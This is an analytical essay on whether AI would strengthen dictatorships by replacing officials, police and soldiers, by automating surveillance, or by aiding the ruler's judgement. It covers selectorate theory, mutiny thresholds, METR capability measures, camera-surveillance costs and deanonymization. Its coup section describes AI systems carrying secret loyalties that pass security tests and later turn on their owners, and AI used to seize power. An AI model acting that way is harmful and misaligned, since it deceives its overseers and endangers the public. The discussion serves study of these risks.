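# Does AI-enabled authoritarianism depend on the ruler's competence, or on surveillance and control of cognitive labour?

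## What a ruler needs from other people

In AI-enabled authoritarianism, rulers whom voters cannot remove use artificial intelligence to watch, govern or coerce the people under them. Many researchers and commentators fear that advanced AI will let such rulers hold power more completely, and for longer, than any ruler has so far, but they disagree about how. Some expect AI to do the work of the officials, police and soldiers on whom every ruler has depended, or to read everything that a state collects about its citizens. Others focus on the ruler's own limits in judgement, attention and lifespan, which AI might loosen.

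Comparing two imaginary rulers helps to separate the ruler's competence from control of the staff. The first has ordinary ability, but obedient AI systems have replaced his clerks, analysts, police and soldiers. The second has human staff, but she reads people and events far better than anyone around her. If the first ruler's regime would be harder to remove, the danger lies mainly in who controls the staff, whereas if the second's would be, it lies in how AI might add to the ruler's own abilities. The comparison is artificial in one respect, since an AI system that can do an analyst's job can also give advice, and a real ruler would probably get some of both the labour and the advice. To keep the two apart, the first ruler has to be someone who ignores good advice, which is easy to imagine.

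Here, an authoritarian regime means a government whose leaders cannot be removed by free and fair elections. A totalitarian regime is an authoritarian regime that also tries to control private life, belief and association. Stephen Kotkin, a biographer of Stalin, drew a rougher distinction in an interview with Patel (*Stephen Kotkin — How Stalin became the most powerful dictator in history*), calling tsarist Russia a "vegetarian" regime compared with the "carnivores" of Stalin and Hitler. His distinction concerns how harshly a regime represses people, which usually but not necessarily goes together with how much of their lives it tries to control.

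The ruler is the person or small group with the final say. Cognitive labour is the thinking, reading, judging, planning and communicating that people such as clerks, analysts, censors and officers do as work. AI staff are AI systems that do the work of officials, analysts, police or soldiers for a ruler. Much of what police and soldiers do is physical, so replacing them entirely would take robots as well as software.

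### The ruler's own competence

Competence means the ruler's own abilities, not those of the staff. Most people have judgement in mind, which is the ability to choose well with the information available and to know whom to trust and when to give way. Competence also includes attention, the number of matters a ruler can personally consider, which is limited by the hours in the day. Lifespan counts too, because it determines how long the regime can use the ruler's judgement and attention.

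A ruler has too little time to handle everything personally. Working twelve hours a day, every day of the year, and giving each matter ten minutes, a ruler could settle 72 matters a day, or about 26,000 a year. In East Germany, one percent of the population served as informants on top of the full-time staff of the Stasi, the secret police, according to Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a blog post by an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity. In a country of some 16 million people, that makes about 160,000 informants. If each had filed one report a month, nearly two million reports would have arrived every year. Even a genius could not have read them all, so the ruler had to rely on other people to sort, summarise and discard them.

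A ruler can miss a warning for lack of time, or read it and draw the wrong conclusion through poor judgement. AI that condensed two million reports into a page would help with the first problem but might do nothing for the second.

### Five tasks of rule

This reference divides ruling into knowing, deciding, enforcing, producing and lasting, though other writers divide it differently. The division is useful because rulers have needed different people for each task, and AI may take over one task long before another.

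To find out who is dissatisfied, who is plotting and what is going wrong, rulers have needed informers, and police to recruit them and read their reports. Kotkin described to Patel how this worked on the officials around Stalin. An official's driver reported on conversations in the back seat, his maid reported to the secret police, and the police listened to his telephone. Informing also made officials afraid to confide in each other. An official who thought Stalin was ruining the country could not safely tell a colleague, because the colleague might be a provocateur sent to test him, or might denounce him for fear that the official himself was the provocateur. Men who would all have gained from removing Stalin therefore could not find out that they agreed.

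Deciding what the regime will do requires advisers who lay out the options and officials who turn a choice into instructions. Stalin's decision to force the peasants into collective farms shows how much can depend on one person. By Kotkin's account, the other leading Bolsheviks also wanted to be rid of private farming, but they thought the attempt would fail and criticised Stalin while he was making it. He pressed on through famine and resistance. Even so, his part was to sign the decree. The party then passed it down to activists in the villages, who carried it out "or not, as the case might be".

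That last step, enforcement, is the work of the coercive apparatus: the police, security services, armed forces, courts and prisons. It typically fails through defection, when officials, officers or soldiers refuse the ruler's orders or join the opposition. In Petrograd, the Russian capital, workers marched for bread in early 1917. The tsar's secret police was too small to contain them, so the regime sent in the army and told it to shoot. But the soldiers were peasants in uniform, many of the workers had recently been peasants themselves, and some still went home to the same villages for the harvest. The soldiers did not shoot, and the monarchy fell. Kotkin compares such moments to a run on a bank, in which an institution that looks solid collapses once enough people doubt it at the same time. "The repressive apparatus is not a machine", he told Patel; it consists of people who grew up among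 those whom they must repress. If AI staff replaced them and obeyed, the ruler would no longer depend on people with such ties.

Producing means getting the food, goods, weapons and revenue on which a state runs. Late tsarist Russia needed a modern army to compete with other powers, which required steel, chemicals and armaments, and therefore factory workers and engineers. The regime did not want the workers to strike or the engineers to have views about the constitution. It was so wary of students that it allowed no university in the Caucasus, and revolutionary unrest repeatedly closed the universities elsewhere. The regime was repressing people it needed, and Kotkin sees the same dilemma today in China, Iran and Russia.

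The remaining task is to make the regime last through illness, reform and a change of leader. This takes an elite that expects the system to continue and, sooner or later, a successor. The Soviet Union failed at this under Mikhail Gorbachev, who opened the Communist Party to debate in the hope of reviving it, without meaning to end its monopoly on power. Kotkin argues that once members could disagree within the party, nothing stopped them from asking for a different party, and the monopoly dissolved.

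The Russian cases differ on which of the two imagined rulers would have done better. A cleverer tsar would have faced the same soldiers in Petrograd, and there is little reason to think that they would have fired for him, though AI staff might have. Better judgement could still have mattered earlier. After the revolution of 1905 the tsar made constitutional concessions, regretted them almost at once and tried to take them back. A shrewder man might have used them to avoid 1917 altogether. Gorbachev's case favours the clever ruler more plainly, because the fatal policy came from the top and a perfectly obedient staff would have carried it out.

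### Whom a ruler has to pay

Selectorate theory, from political science, describes how a ruler depends on other people. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets it out as a mathematical model. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the smallest group within the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Lecture slides from the University of Chicago's *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2019) give typical cases. In a one-party state, the selectorate is the party's members and the winning coalition is its central committee. In a junta, the selectorate is the officer corps and the winning coalition is a critical group of generals and colonels.

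Leaders keep their coalition's support by providing public goods, which everyone enjoys, and private goods such as bribes and monopolies, which go only to supporters. Suppose a leader has $1,000, and spending all of it on a public good would be worth $20 to each person in the country. A coalition of 10 will prefer private goods, because each supporter can get up to $100, but a coalition of 100 will prefer the public good, because each share would be at most $10. Supporters start to prefer the public good once the coalition grows beyond 50, because each share is then worth less than $20.

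A small coalition is also cheap to keep because supporters who defect to a challenger may be left out of his coalition, whatever he promised them. In the model, a defector's chance of a place is W/S, the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. If the coalition has 10 members and the selectorate 100, that chance is one in ten; if the selectorate has 1,000, it is one in a hundred. The lower the chance, the less the ruler has to pay supporters to keep them loyal, and he can spend the rest as he likes. Critics have disputed the statistical tests behind the theory. Its creators conceded a point about how some of those tests handled other variables, but stood by the claim that coalition size predicts the mix of public and private goods.

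In this theory, AI could change W, the size of the winning coalition. If a ruler needs certain generals only because their troops might refuse to fight, and machines replace the troops, the generals may drop out of the coalition, and the remaining members would be cheaper to keep. But the engineers who run the machines might take the generals' place. The theory is less helpful for understanding people lower in the hierarchy. Under the Chicago classification, the Petrograd soldiers belonged to neither the coalition nor the selectorate. They had no say in choosing a leader, but the tsar fell when they held their fire. A ruler needs some people for their political backing and many more to do the work, and AI could remove the need for either group without removing the need for the other.

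### Seizing power, holding it and governing well

Which ruler is harder to remove is a question about holding power. People arguing about AI and dictatorship often switch from that to seizing power or governing well, and evidence about one of these can be misleading when applied to another.

A small group that took over a capital with the help of an AI system would still have to collect taxes and be obeyed the following year to stay in power. The revolutionaries of the Paris Commune seized the French capital in 1871, but government troops soon crushed them, while the Bolsheviks seized power in 1917 and kept it.

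A ruler can also govern badly and keep power. Collectivisation damaged Soviet farming so badly that the country was still importing wheat decades later, yet Stalin emerged with a much larger secret police and a firmer hold on power. Selectorate theory offers an explanation. Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argued at Harvard in Growth Lab's *#DevTalks* (2022) that when the ruler's coalition is small, good policy is bad politics, because money spent on the public does not go to the ruler's supporters. In their data, leaders who have been in office longer preside over slower growth and face fewer coups and revolutions. Bueno de Mesquita attributed the slower growth to fewer public goods and more corruption, but presented this as a conjecture they had yet to prove. The judgement that keeps a ruler in office is therefore largely about people, and excellent judgement about economics might not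 make a ruler safer and might even make them less safe.

A common argument from Soviet history also moves from evidence about governing well to a conclusion about holding power. Kotkin told Patel that Soviet leaders in the 1970s and 1980s hoped computers would cure the planned economy without political reform. Computers did not cure it, and Kotkin offers this as a reason to doubt that technology will rescue the Chinese Communist Party, though he allows that the cases are few. But the failure of planning software is weak evidence about whether cameras and censors can keep a badly governed country quiet. Kotkin separately argues that technology cannot supply legitimacy and that enforcers desert a regime they no longer believe in, which does bear on holding power.

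### Four views of what AI changes

The replacement view is that AI matters because it can supply the large, obedient bureaucracy that authoritarian rule has always required. This view appears in Windows on Theory and in Schneier on Security's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025), which warns that an executive who replaced civil servants with AI could immediately change what a government does.

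The surveillance view emphasizes a ruler's ability to know what people are doing. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* holds that states can already get the data and have lacked only the manpower to read it, though it also raises concerns about obedient AI soldiers and officials. In Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, Molly Roberts makes the point about automated reading more cautiously and expects AI to help protesters at times as well.

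The judgement view holds that the value of staff and data depends entirely on how well the ruler uses them. It draws on studies of dictatorship that were not written to defend this view. Kotkin says that the men around Stalin could see he was "unusually good at dictatorship", and *Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) models why insecure rulers pick mediocre but loyal advisers over able ones.

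According to the enhancement view, held mostly by writers on the far future, technology could lift the ruler's personal limits by extending their life, improving their mind, or uploading it. Uploading is a hypothetical technology that would run a particular person's mind as software.

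## The view that AI matters because it replaces officials, police and soldiers

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out repression, and those people could refuse. Kotkin emphasised this when he spoke to Patel in July 2025. His main example is the Petrograd soldiers who would not shoot in 1917, but he thinks refusal can begin anywhere in the chain of command, with a minister, a general, the officer sent to make an arrest or the people doing the surveillance. A longer chain makes refusal more likely. If an order had to pass through six people, and each had a 95 percent chance of passing it on, it would get through all six only about 74 percent of the time.

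In Kotkin's account, enforcers obeyed because they believed in the regime or had a stake in it. When revolutionaries seized power in Bavaria after the First World War, the German army put them down easily, although its soldiers were peasants, like Russia's. German peasants had more land than Russian ones and so had something to defend, while Russian peasants were seizing land themselves. About a decade later, young Soviet activists took grain from starving villages because they believed they were ending war and exploitation. One of them, Lev Kopelev, did it in his native village. A ruler who depends on such people has to keep them convinced or satisfied, which gives them some hold over him.

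Kotkin concludes that technology will not save such regimes because it cannot give them legitimacy. It might win the Chinese Communist Party a few more decades of support, as economic growth did before, but he does not expect that support to be permanent. His argument about desertion, however, applies only while the enforcers are people, and he himself contrasted them with AI. Those who fear AI accept his premise that disbelief brings down a regime by making its enforcers desert, but they conclude that technology could save such a regime, since one with machines for enforcers could be hated and survive. It would be safe from mutiny, though strikes or a split in the leadership might still bring it down.

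### A tax office without witnesses

Boaz Barak makes this case in his March 2026 Windows on Theory post, using the Internal Revenue Service, the US federal tax agency, as an example. If AI replaced the agency's workforce, its leaders could investigate their political enemies on a large scale. They would give each AI agent one file and an ordinary instruction to audit it. Each audit might look entirely proper, and no single file would show that all the targets belonged to the opposition.

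A human examiner might recognise that their work was part of a persecution. Barak points out that a person goes home, reads the news and understands the wider context, while a language model has only the information it is given during its task. Even a model that would refuse to persecute anyone could therefore take part in persecution, because it lacked the information to recognise it. Whether a model would refuse an order it did recognise as persecution is a separate question.

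Replacing the examiners with AI also removes witnesses. If auditing one opponent took 40 hours, auditing 50,000 would take two million hours, a year's work for about 1,100 people. Any of them could leak the list of opponents. With AI agents, the leaders would need only the few people who draw up the list and run the system.

Barak says this requires no progress in robotics or other physical technology, since a government already has a monopoly on violence. He says it does not require exceptional intelligence either, and he thinks current models can arguably do, or nearly do, much of the agency's work. These modest requirements make his version of the replacement view the easiest to test.

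His example fits a democracy sliding into authoritarianism better than it fits a settled dictatorship. American tax officials might well refuse to harass the opposition with audits, so replacing them with AI would remove a real obstacle. But an audit does harm only if the courts uphold it and someone collects the money, so independent judges could still weaken the whole campaign. In an established dictatorship, judges and tax officials mostly obey already, so the ruler would gain scale and secrecy but little extra obedience.

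### Orders that people would not carry out

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is more concerned with violence. He argues that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that there are often limits to how inhumane people will be, whereas an autocracy that used AI would have no such limits. Kotkin describes what happens when soldiers refuse a ruler's order. The limit Amodei describes can work even when nobody refuses, because a ruler who expects refusal may never give the order.

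His worst case is an army of millions or even billions of armed drones, coordinated by AI, that could follow every citizen around. He worries that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could operate such an army without anyone else's cooperation. He also worries about democracies, because AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around the safeguards against turning its army on the population. A balance of power between countries would not help the people inside them, because each government could still repress a population that had no comparable AI of its own.

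Soviet history casts some doubt on how far people's unwillingness to carry out orders has restrained rulers. Kotkin told Patel that Stalin found enough people to force a hundred million peasants into collective farms. Such unwillingness had brought down the tsar, but Stalin had a movement of believers behind him. Obedient machines would therefore matter most to rulers without such a movement, who are probably the majority of authoritarian rulers today.

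Amodei also assumes much stronger AI than Barak does. By "powerful AI" he means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies. He wrote that it could be one or two years away, or considerably further. A ruler could misuse an automated tax office long before anyone built a drone army on that scale.

### Loyal machines and coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out a fuller argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They mainly discuss a small group seizing power, possibly in an established democracy, but their three mechanisms are also relevant to a ruler already in power.

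In the simplest case, a political or military leader replaces human personnel with AI systems that are loyal to that leader alone. People planning a coup have always had to win over soldiers and officials, or at least keep them from interfering. With enough loyal machines they could skip this step. A sitting ruler could use the same machines to defend himself, so the mechanism applies to holding power much as it does to seizing it.

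Davidson and his co-authors also describe secret loyalties, where the people who build an AI system could make it serve them while it appears to serve its buyer. Military robots might pass every security test, enter service and then turn on the government that bought them. For an established ruler this is mostly a threat. Stalin could send a provocateur to test an official's loyalty, but an AI system could be designed to pass such tests. A ruler who cannot inspect the system himself has to trust engineers who can, so he still has some human subordinates to fear.

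Their remaining mechanism is exclusive access to AI that far surpasses people at developing weapons, planning strategy, persuading the public and attacking computer networks. A few officials or company leaders might have this access and use it to gather power until they could stage a coup. They would not need to replace any staff, and the benefit of better strategic planning belongs with the arguments about a ruler's judgement.

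Among other safeguards for democracies, the three recommend audits for secret loyalties and several independent suppliers of AI for critical systems. A dictator would also have reasons to adopt both. An audit could expose a disloyal supplier, and having several suppliers would prevent any one of them from disarming him. But he would also need more engineers, which would undo some of the advantage of replacing people. All of this reasoning is about systems that nobody is known to have built.

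### When one defection leads to the next

Whether someone joins a mutiny or a bank run depends on how many others have already joined. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled such situations in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) by giving each person a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person joins them.

Suppose each of 100 officers will defect once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one officer at each number. The officer with threshold 0 defects unprompted, which is enough for the officer with threshold 1 to follow, and so on until all 100 have defected. If an obedient machine replaces the officer with threshold 1, the first officer still defects, but the next most willing needs to see two defectors and sees only one. The mutiny stops at one defector, although the other 98 officers are as disaffected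 as before.

The ruler gains less if he replaces the wrong officer. If a machine replaces the officer whose threshold is 50, the mutiny stops only after 50 officers have defected, which might well be enough to overthrow the ruler. One machine also doesn't help much when officers share thresholds. Suppose the thresholds run from 0 to 49, with two officers at each number, and the ruler replaces one of the two at threshold 1. The other still defects, and so do the rest of the 99 remaining officers.

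A ruler who cannot tell which officer matters would have to replace many of them. If he replaced one officer in each of the 50 pairs with a machine, the remaining 50 officers would all still defect but the machines would not, so he would survive if half of his force could hold the capital.

The model holds thresholds fixed, but a lost war or an order to shoot their neighbours can lower everyone's threshold at once, as in Kotkin's bank run. It also assumes that officers can see who has defected, which rulers try hard to prevent, and it gives a paymaster's defection the same weight as a tank commander's. Machines could also change how the remaining people behave. An officer has less hope of success if he expects the machines to keep firing, but he also has less to lose if he expects one to take his job next month.

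Machines may also fail in ways that the example rules out. A single fault or successful hack could stop all 50 copies of an AI system from working, whereas 50 officers would each have to be persuaded separately.

### Whether current AI could do the office work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how much work they can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time it takes a human expert. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Its 80 percent horizon, defined the same way, is shorter.

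Researchers have struggled to measure AI models as they improve. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update, which used much longer tasks, in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information and reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

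A tax office does not need AI that can complete such long tasks. METR explains that solving 1,000 one-hour problems in a row is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and much clerical work has this form. An agency that wants to audit a million households needs a system that can do one audit well and repeat it.

Replacing officials does require reliability, and a clerk who succeeded only four times in five would be doing poor work. METR publishes no 99 percent horizon, because measuring one accurately would require many more tasks, including very short ones, but a rough estimate is possible. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's results. If such a curve, on a logarithmic scale of task length, passed 50 percent at 40 hours and 80 percent at 8 hours, it would pass 99 percent at about 12 minutes. The 8 hours is an invented figure, and a fitted curve is least trustworthy at its ends,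 but a system that completes week-long projects half the time could plainly still be unreliable on short jobs. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. If the 99 percent horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from 12 minutes to 8 hours in about 19 months.

An office can also work around some of the failures. METR tested GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who learned which files the system handled well could give it those and keep a smaller human staff for the others.

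How much the remaining errors matter depends on what the office is for. An agency that handled ten million tax returns with an error rate of 1 percent would make 100,000 mistakes, many of them harming people who had done nothing wrong. A ruler who only wanted to harass 10,000 opponents might not mind if the system botched 2,000 of the cases. Stalin's police tolerated much worse. Kotkin told Patel that they arrested people they knew might be innocent, to be sure of catching every enemy. The ruler has more to fear from mistakes against his own supporters, such as freezing the bank account of a general whose troops he needs. A second AI check would cut an error rate of one in five to one in 25 if the two checks erred independently, but copies of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes.

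The tests also leave out much of what makes official work difficult. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a professional's daily work, because most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He points out that in METR's tasks the model never has to work with or against anyone else, and a mistake seldom has serious consequences. Auditing a tax return against a rule book is fairly close to such a task, but questioning a suspect or working out which colonel is lying is much less like one, because the other person is trying to deceive the questioner.

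Later evidence points the same way. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), in its November tests METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's benchmark with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds much shorter horizons on the real work. He writes that at 80 percent success, OpenAI's horizon on its own work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's newest model solves extremely hard problems yet often misunderstands what its user wants. That is one commentator's impression, but it would be a serious fault in an official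 whose superiors give vague orders.

Barak's claim therefore looks plausible for rule-bound paperwork with some human supervision, but it is much weaker for the parts of police and intelligence work that consist of judging people.

### Arrests need bodies

If an AI system drafts a warrant, a person or machine still has to make the arrest. Robots and drones could do some of this physical work. Amodei cites the war in Ukraine as evidence that drone warfare has already arrived, though he says the drones are not yet fully autonomous. Barak doubts that large AI models running in distant data centres will ever steer armed drones. Autonomous drones are useful mainly because they keep working when an enemy jams their radio links, so the model has to run on the drone itself. This obstacle could matter less to a ruler policing his own capital than to an army at war, because he might face little jamming.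 But he would still need some other way to search flats and take prisoners to court, since drones that can follow or kill people can't do either.

Much coercion needs no force when it happens. Officials at a desk can freeze a bank account, cancel a passport or dismiss someone from a state job, and AI systems could do the same. Police would then be needed only for people who resisted.

For those cases, a ruler could keep a small human force and let AI direct it. Suppose a team of six officers can make one arrest a day. Three hundred officers could then make 50 arrests a day, or about 18,000 a year. A ruler could pay 300 people lavishly and choose them for their loyalty, which he could hardly do with a conscript army. But they would know that he had nobody else. In the terms of selectorate theory, they would have joined the winning coalition, and they could demand more in return for their loyalty.

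A force of 300 officers also could not face a crowd of 100,000. The tsar's secret police, which mostly followed intellectuals and read their letters, had the same weakness in Petrograd. A ruler with a small force would have to identify the organisers and arrest them before a crowd formed.

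## The view that AI matters because it can watch everyone

A small police force can only arrest organisers whom someone has already found. Supporters of the surveillance view expect AI to matter most in finding them. They argue that states already collect far more data about their citizens than their staff can read, so a ruler would learn a great deal from having enough analysts to read it, but little from another million cameras.

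Dwarkesh Patel pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the Fourth Amendment, the US constitution's protection against unreasonable searches, does not cover data that people share with a bank, phone carrier or email provider. Agencies can buy such records in bulk and read them without a warrant. Amodei thinks the government could probably also record every conversation on public streets without violating the constitution. Sorting through the recordings used to be too much work, but AI could transcribe them all and infer most citizens' loyalties.

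Schneier and Jon Penney explain in *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* that AI automates the work of understanding what people say to each other, which used to take human analysts. Computers were already recording where people go, whom they contact and what they buy long before that.

### How many people the Stasi needed

East Germany relied on people to watch its population. Jedlitschka (2012), in *The Lives of Others*, counts 91,000 full-time Stasi employees in 1989, one for every 180 people in a country of 16.4 million. The Soviet KGB had one employee for every 595 people. The Stasi also had about 189,000 informers, roughly one for every 90 citizens, according to the Bundesarchiv's *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS*. To match the Stasi's ratio of employees alone, the United States, with about 340 million people, would need 1.9 million secret police.

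Many of the Stasi's 91,000 staff never read a report. Gieseke's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit* includes a guard regiment in the total, and the Stasi also employed bodyguards and passport inspectors. Although its staff more than doubled between 1968 and 1982, it looked closely at only some of the people it recorded. Its central card index covered six million people, about a million of them West Germans, but Jedlitschka notes that files ranged from a few pages to more than a hundred volumes.

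Automated reading is far cheaper than paying people to read. Suppose every East German had spoken or written 10,000 words a day and the Stasi had captured them all. Suppliers of language models charge by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long, and the whole country would have produced about 219 billion tokens a day. At ten cents per million tokens, a model could read everything once for about $22,000 a day, or $8 million a year, which would pay 160 analysts $50,000 each. A model this cheap would miss things that a suspicious officer would notice, but even one 100 times as expensive would cost far less than 91,000 salaries.

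But informers also infiltrated opposition groups and took part in what the Bundesarchiv calls "psychic demolition", the Stasi's covert campaigns to demoralise its targets. Phones and cameras can pick up some of what an informer would hear, and an AI system could join an online group under a false name, but it could not join one that met in someone's kitchen.

### What it would cost to watch every camera in America

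In March 2026 Patel estimated the cost of having AI look at every security camera in the United States. He assumed 100 million cameras and one frame from each every ten seconds, or about 3.15 million frames per camera a year. At 1,000 tokens a frame and $0.10 per million tokens, processing them would cost about $315 per camera. The total for all the cameras is $31.5 billion a year, or about $30 billion in Patel's round figures. Human guards could hardly do the job, because it would take 22 million of them if each watched 20 screens and every seat needed 4.4 guards to cover nights, weekends and holidays.

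The figure of 100 million cameras looks plausible. According to Security World Market's *US video surveillance market on target for 18 billion by 2030*, suppliers shipped 15.4 million cameras in the United States in 2024. At that rate they would ship 100 million in six and a half years, and many cameras last that long. Sales may have been lower in earlier years, but even if the true number were 50 million, the bill would fall only by half.

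The frame rate could be wrong by much more. A person can walk about 14 metres in ten seconds, far enough to cross many cameras' view between two frames. One frame a second would catch more but cost ten times as much, though simple software could skip the many frames in which nothing has changed. The 1,000 tokens may be enough to describe a street scene but too few to make out a distant face. The price also covers only the model's input, so any notes it writes would cost extra.

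| Assumption changed | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| None | $32 billion |
| One frame every second | $315 billion |
| Software skips 90 percent of frames | $3 billion |
| A 50-token note on each frame, at four times the input price | $38 billion |
| A better model at $1 per million tokens | $315 billion |
| 600 million cameras, roughly Schneier's figure for China | $189 billion |

The ten-cent price is Patel's figure for a "pretty good" open-source model, and a rough estimate of the hardware cost falls in the same range. The cameras would generate ten billion tokens a second. Suppose the model has ten billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and does two calculations per parameter for each token. An AI chip that does 400 trillion calculations a second could then process 20,000 tokens a second, so the job would need 500,000 chips. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $9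 billion a year. These are assumed round numbers, but they suggest that the ten-cent price is not absurdly low and that a government would have to find half a million chips as well as the money.

Patel further assumes that the price of any given level of AI ability falls tenfold every year. The bill would then be $3 billion in 2027, $300 million in 2028 and $3 million in 2030. His conclusion would change little even if prices fell much more slowly. If they merely halved each year, the bill in 2030 would be just under $2 billion, which the US government could easily afford. A poor dictatorship would depend more on the rate, though it would probably have fewer cameras to watch.

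His calculation covers only analysing the frames. The government would first need access to the feeds. According to ABI Research's *Verticalization Is Key to Video Analytics Expansion*, shops have a fifth of the cameras installed in the United States, so officials would have to buy or demand footage from many private owners. A dictator could order the owners to connect their cameras, but would still have to pay for storage. At 100 kilobytes a frame, a year of frames would fill about 32 million terabytes, although keeping only short written notes would take several hundred times less space. Such a note might record that a man in a red coat entered a bank, but to find out who he was, the state would need to match his face or phone to a name.

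Follow-up would be harder to automate. The cameras would produce 864 billion frames a day, so an alarm at one frame in a million would mean 864,000 alarms a day. Checking each for ten minutes would take 18,000 people working eight-hour shifts, and questioning suspects would take more.

### Disagreement that nobody has stated

Amodei thinks a sufficiently powerful AI system could list everyone who disagrees with the government on any number of issues, including people whose words and actions have never made their disagreement explicit. By looking across billions of conversations, it could also detect pockets of disloyalty as they form, and the government could suppress them.

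Researchers have tested the more modest ability to work out who is behind an anonymous profile. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their accounts to their real identities. They removed the identifying details and gave the profiles to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. A skilled investigator could have used the same clues, but might have needed hours for each person.

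The researchers acknowledge that these users were easier to identify than most, because people who link their accounts to their names have little reason to hide. The agent did less well on interviews with scientists published with some details removed. As far as the researchers could check, it identified nine of the 33 it tried.

It is much easier to check whether a system has found the author of a post than whether it has found someone who silently disagrees. A ruler might train a system on known dissidents, but it would learn to recognise people who resemble those the police had already caught. Many other people practise preference falsification, publicly professing support for a regime they privately reject, and they would be labelled as loyal in the training data. The results of Lermen and colleagues are therefore stronger evidence that a state could unmask its anonymous critics than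 that it could compile Amodei's list.

### The calibration dilemma

The main objection to the surveillance view is that prediction systems make mistakes. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that any system for predicting who is dangerous needs a threshold above which it labels a person a risk. Lowering the threshold catches more real opponents but also accuses more innocent people, who may turn against the regime, and raising it has the opposite effect. They call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argue that better engineering cannot remove it.

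The dilemma is sharpest when the base rate, the share of the population that really poses a threat, is very low. In their example, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. If it is right 99 percent of the time about both groups, it will probably catch all ten. It will also flag one percent of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. Only about one flagged person in a thousand is then a real threat. In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of threats that the system catches and f the share of innocent people that it flags, the share of flagged people who are real threats is

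bs / (bs + (1 − b)f).

If the system is looking for one person in 100,000, the rate at which it wrongly flags innocent people matters far more than the share of its targets it catches. For nine flags in ten to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 900,000.

Whether 10,000 false flags from one scan would overwhelm a regime depends on the size of its staff. At the Stasi's ratio, a population of a million would have had about 5,600 secret police, so each would have had fewer than two flagged people to investigate. The system would also have saved them much work by clearing 990,000 people. But if it scanned everyone daily and made new mistakes each time, the police would receive another 10,000 names every day. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect alerts to pile up like this wherever people have to verify them, eliminating the speed that made AI attractive.

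The political damage depends on what the police do to the people on the list. If the police arrest all 10,000, families and colleagues will know that obedience did not protect those arrested. If the police only read their messages more closely, most of the people on the list may never find out. A ruler who uses flags to decide whom to watch can therefore tolerate many more errors than one who uses them to decide whom to imprison.

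### Whether more processing can help

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that "no amount of processing power" can change the arithmetic of rare events. This is too strong, because extra processing may lower the share of innocent people the system flags. Suppose a second system, also 99 percent accurate, re-examines the 10,000 people flagged. If its mistakes are independent of the first system's, it will clear all but about 100 of them. A third such check would leave about one. On average, the three checks would still catch 9.7 of the ten real threats.

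Checks that use the same data are unlikely to be that independent. Half of the 10,000 might look suspicious because of something in the data. One might be a historian who reads banned books for work, and another a man whose brother borrows his phone. Each later check would use the same evidence, so about 5,000 innocent people would still be flagged however many checks the ruler ran. Clearing them would take new information, such as from an interview or the brother's bank records.

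Further processing of the same data can still help when the original system has analysed it badly. Lermen and colleagues, for example, matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, using a system set to answer only when it was confident enough to be right 99 percent of the time. A simple search found 4.4 percent of the matches. When a language model also reasoned about the most likely candidates, the system found 45.1 percent.

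They also examined rare matches, using Reddit accounts. They calculated that if only one account in 10,000 had a match to find, a version of their system could find at least 9 percent of the matches and still be right nine times out of ten. Among a million accounts with 100 matches, it would make about nine correct identifications and one wrong one. The system would raise few false alarms, but it would miss 91 of the 100 matches, as the calibration dilemma predicts. The calculation also depends on a false-alarm rate of about one in a million, and the researchers had only 5,000 accounts without a match to test it on, so the true rate could be hundreds of times higher.

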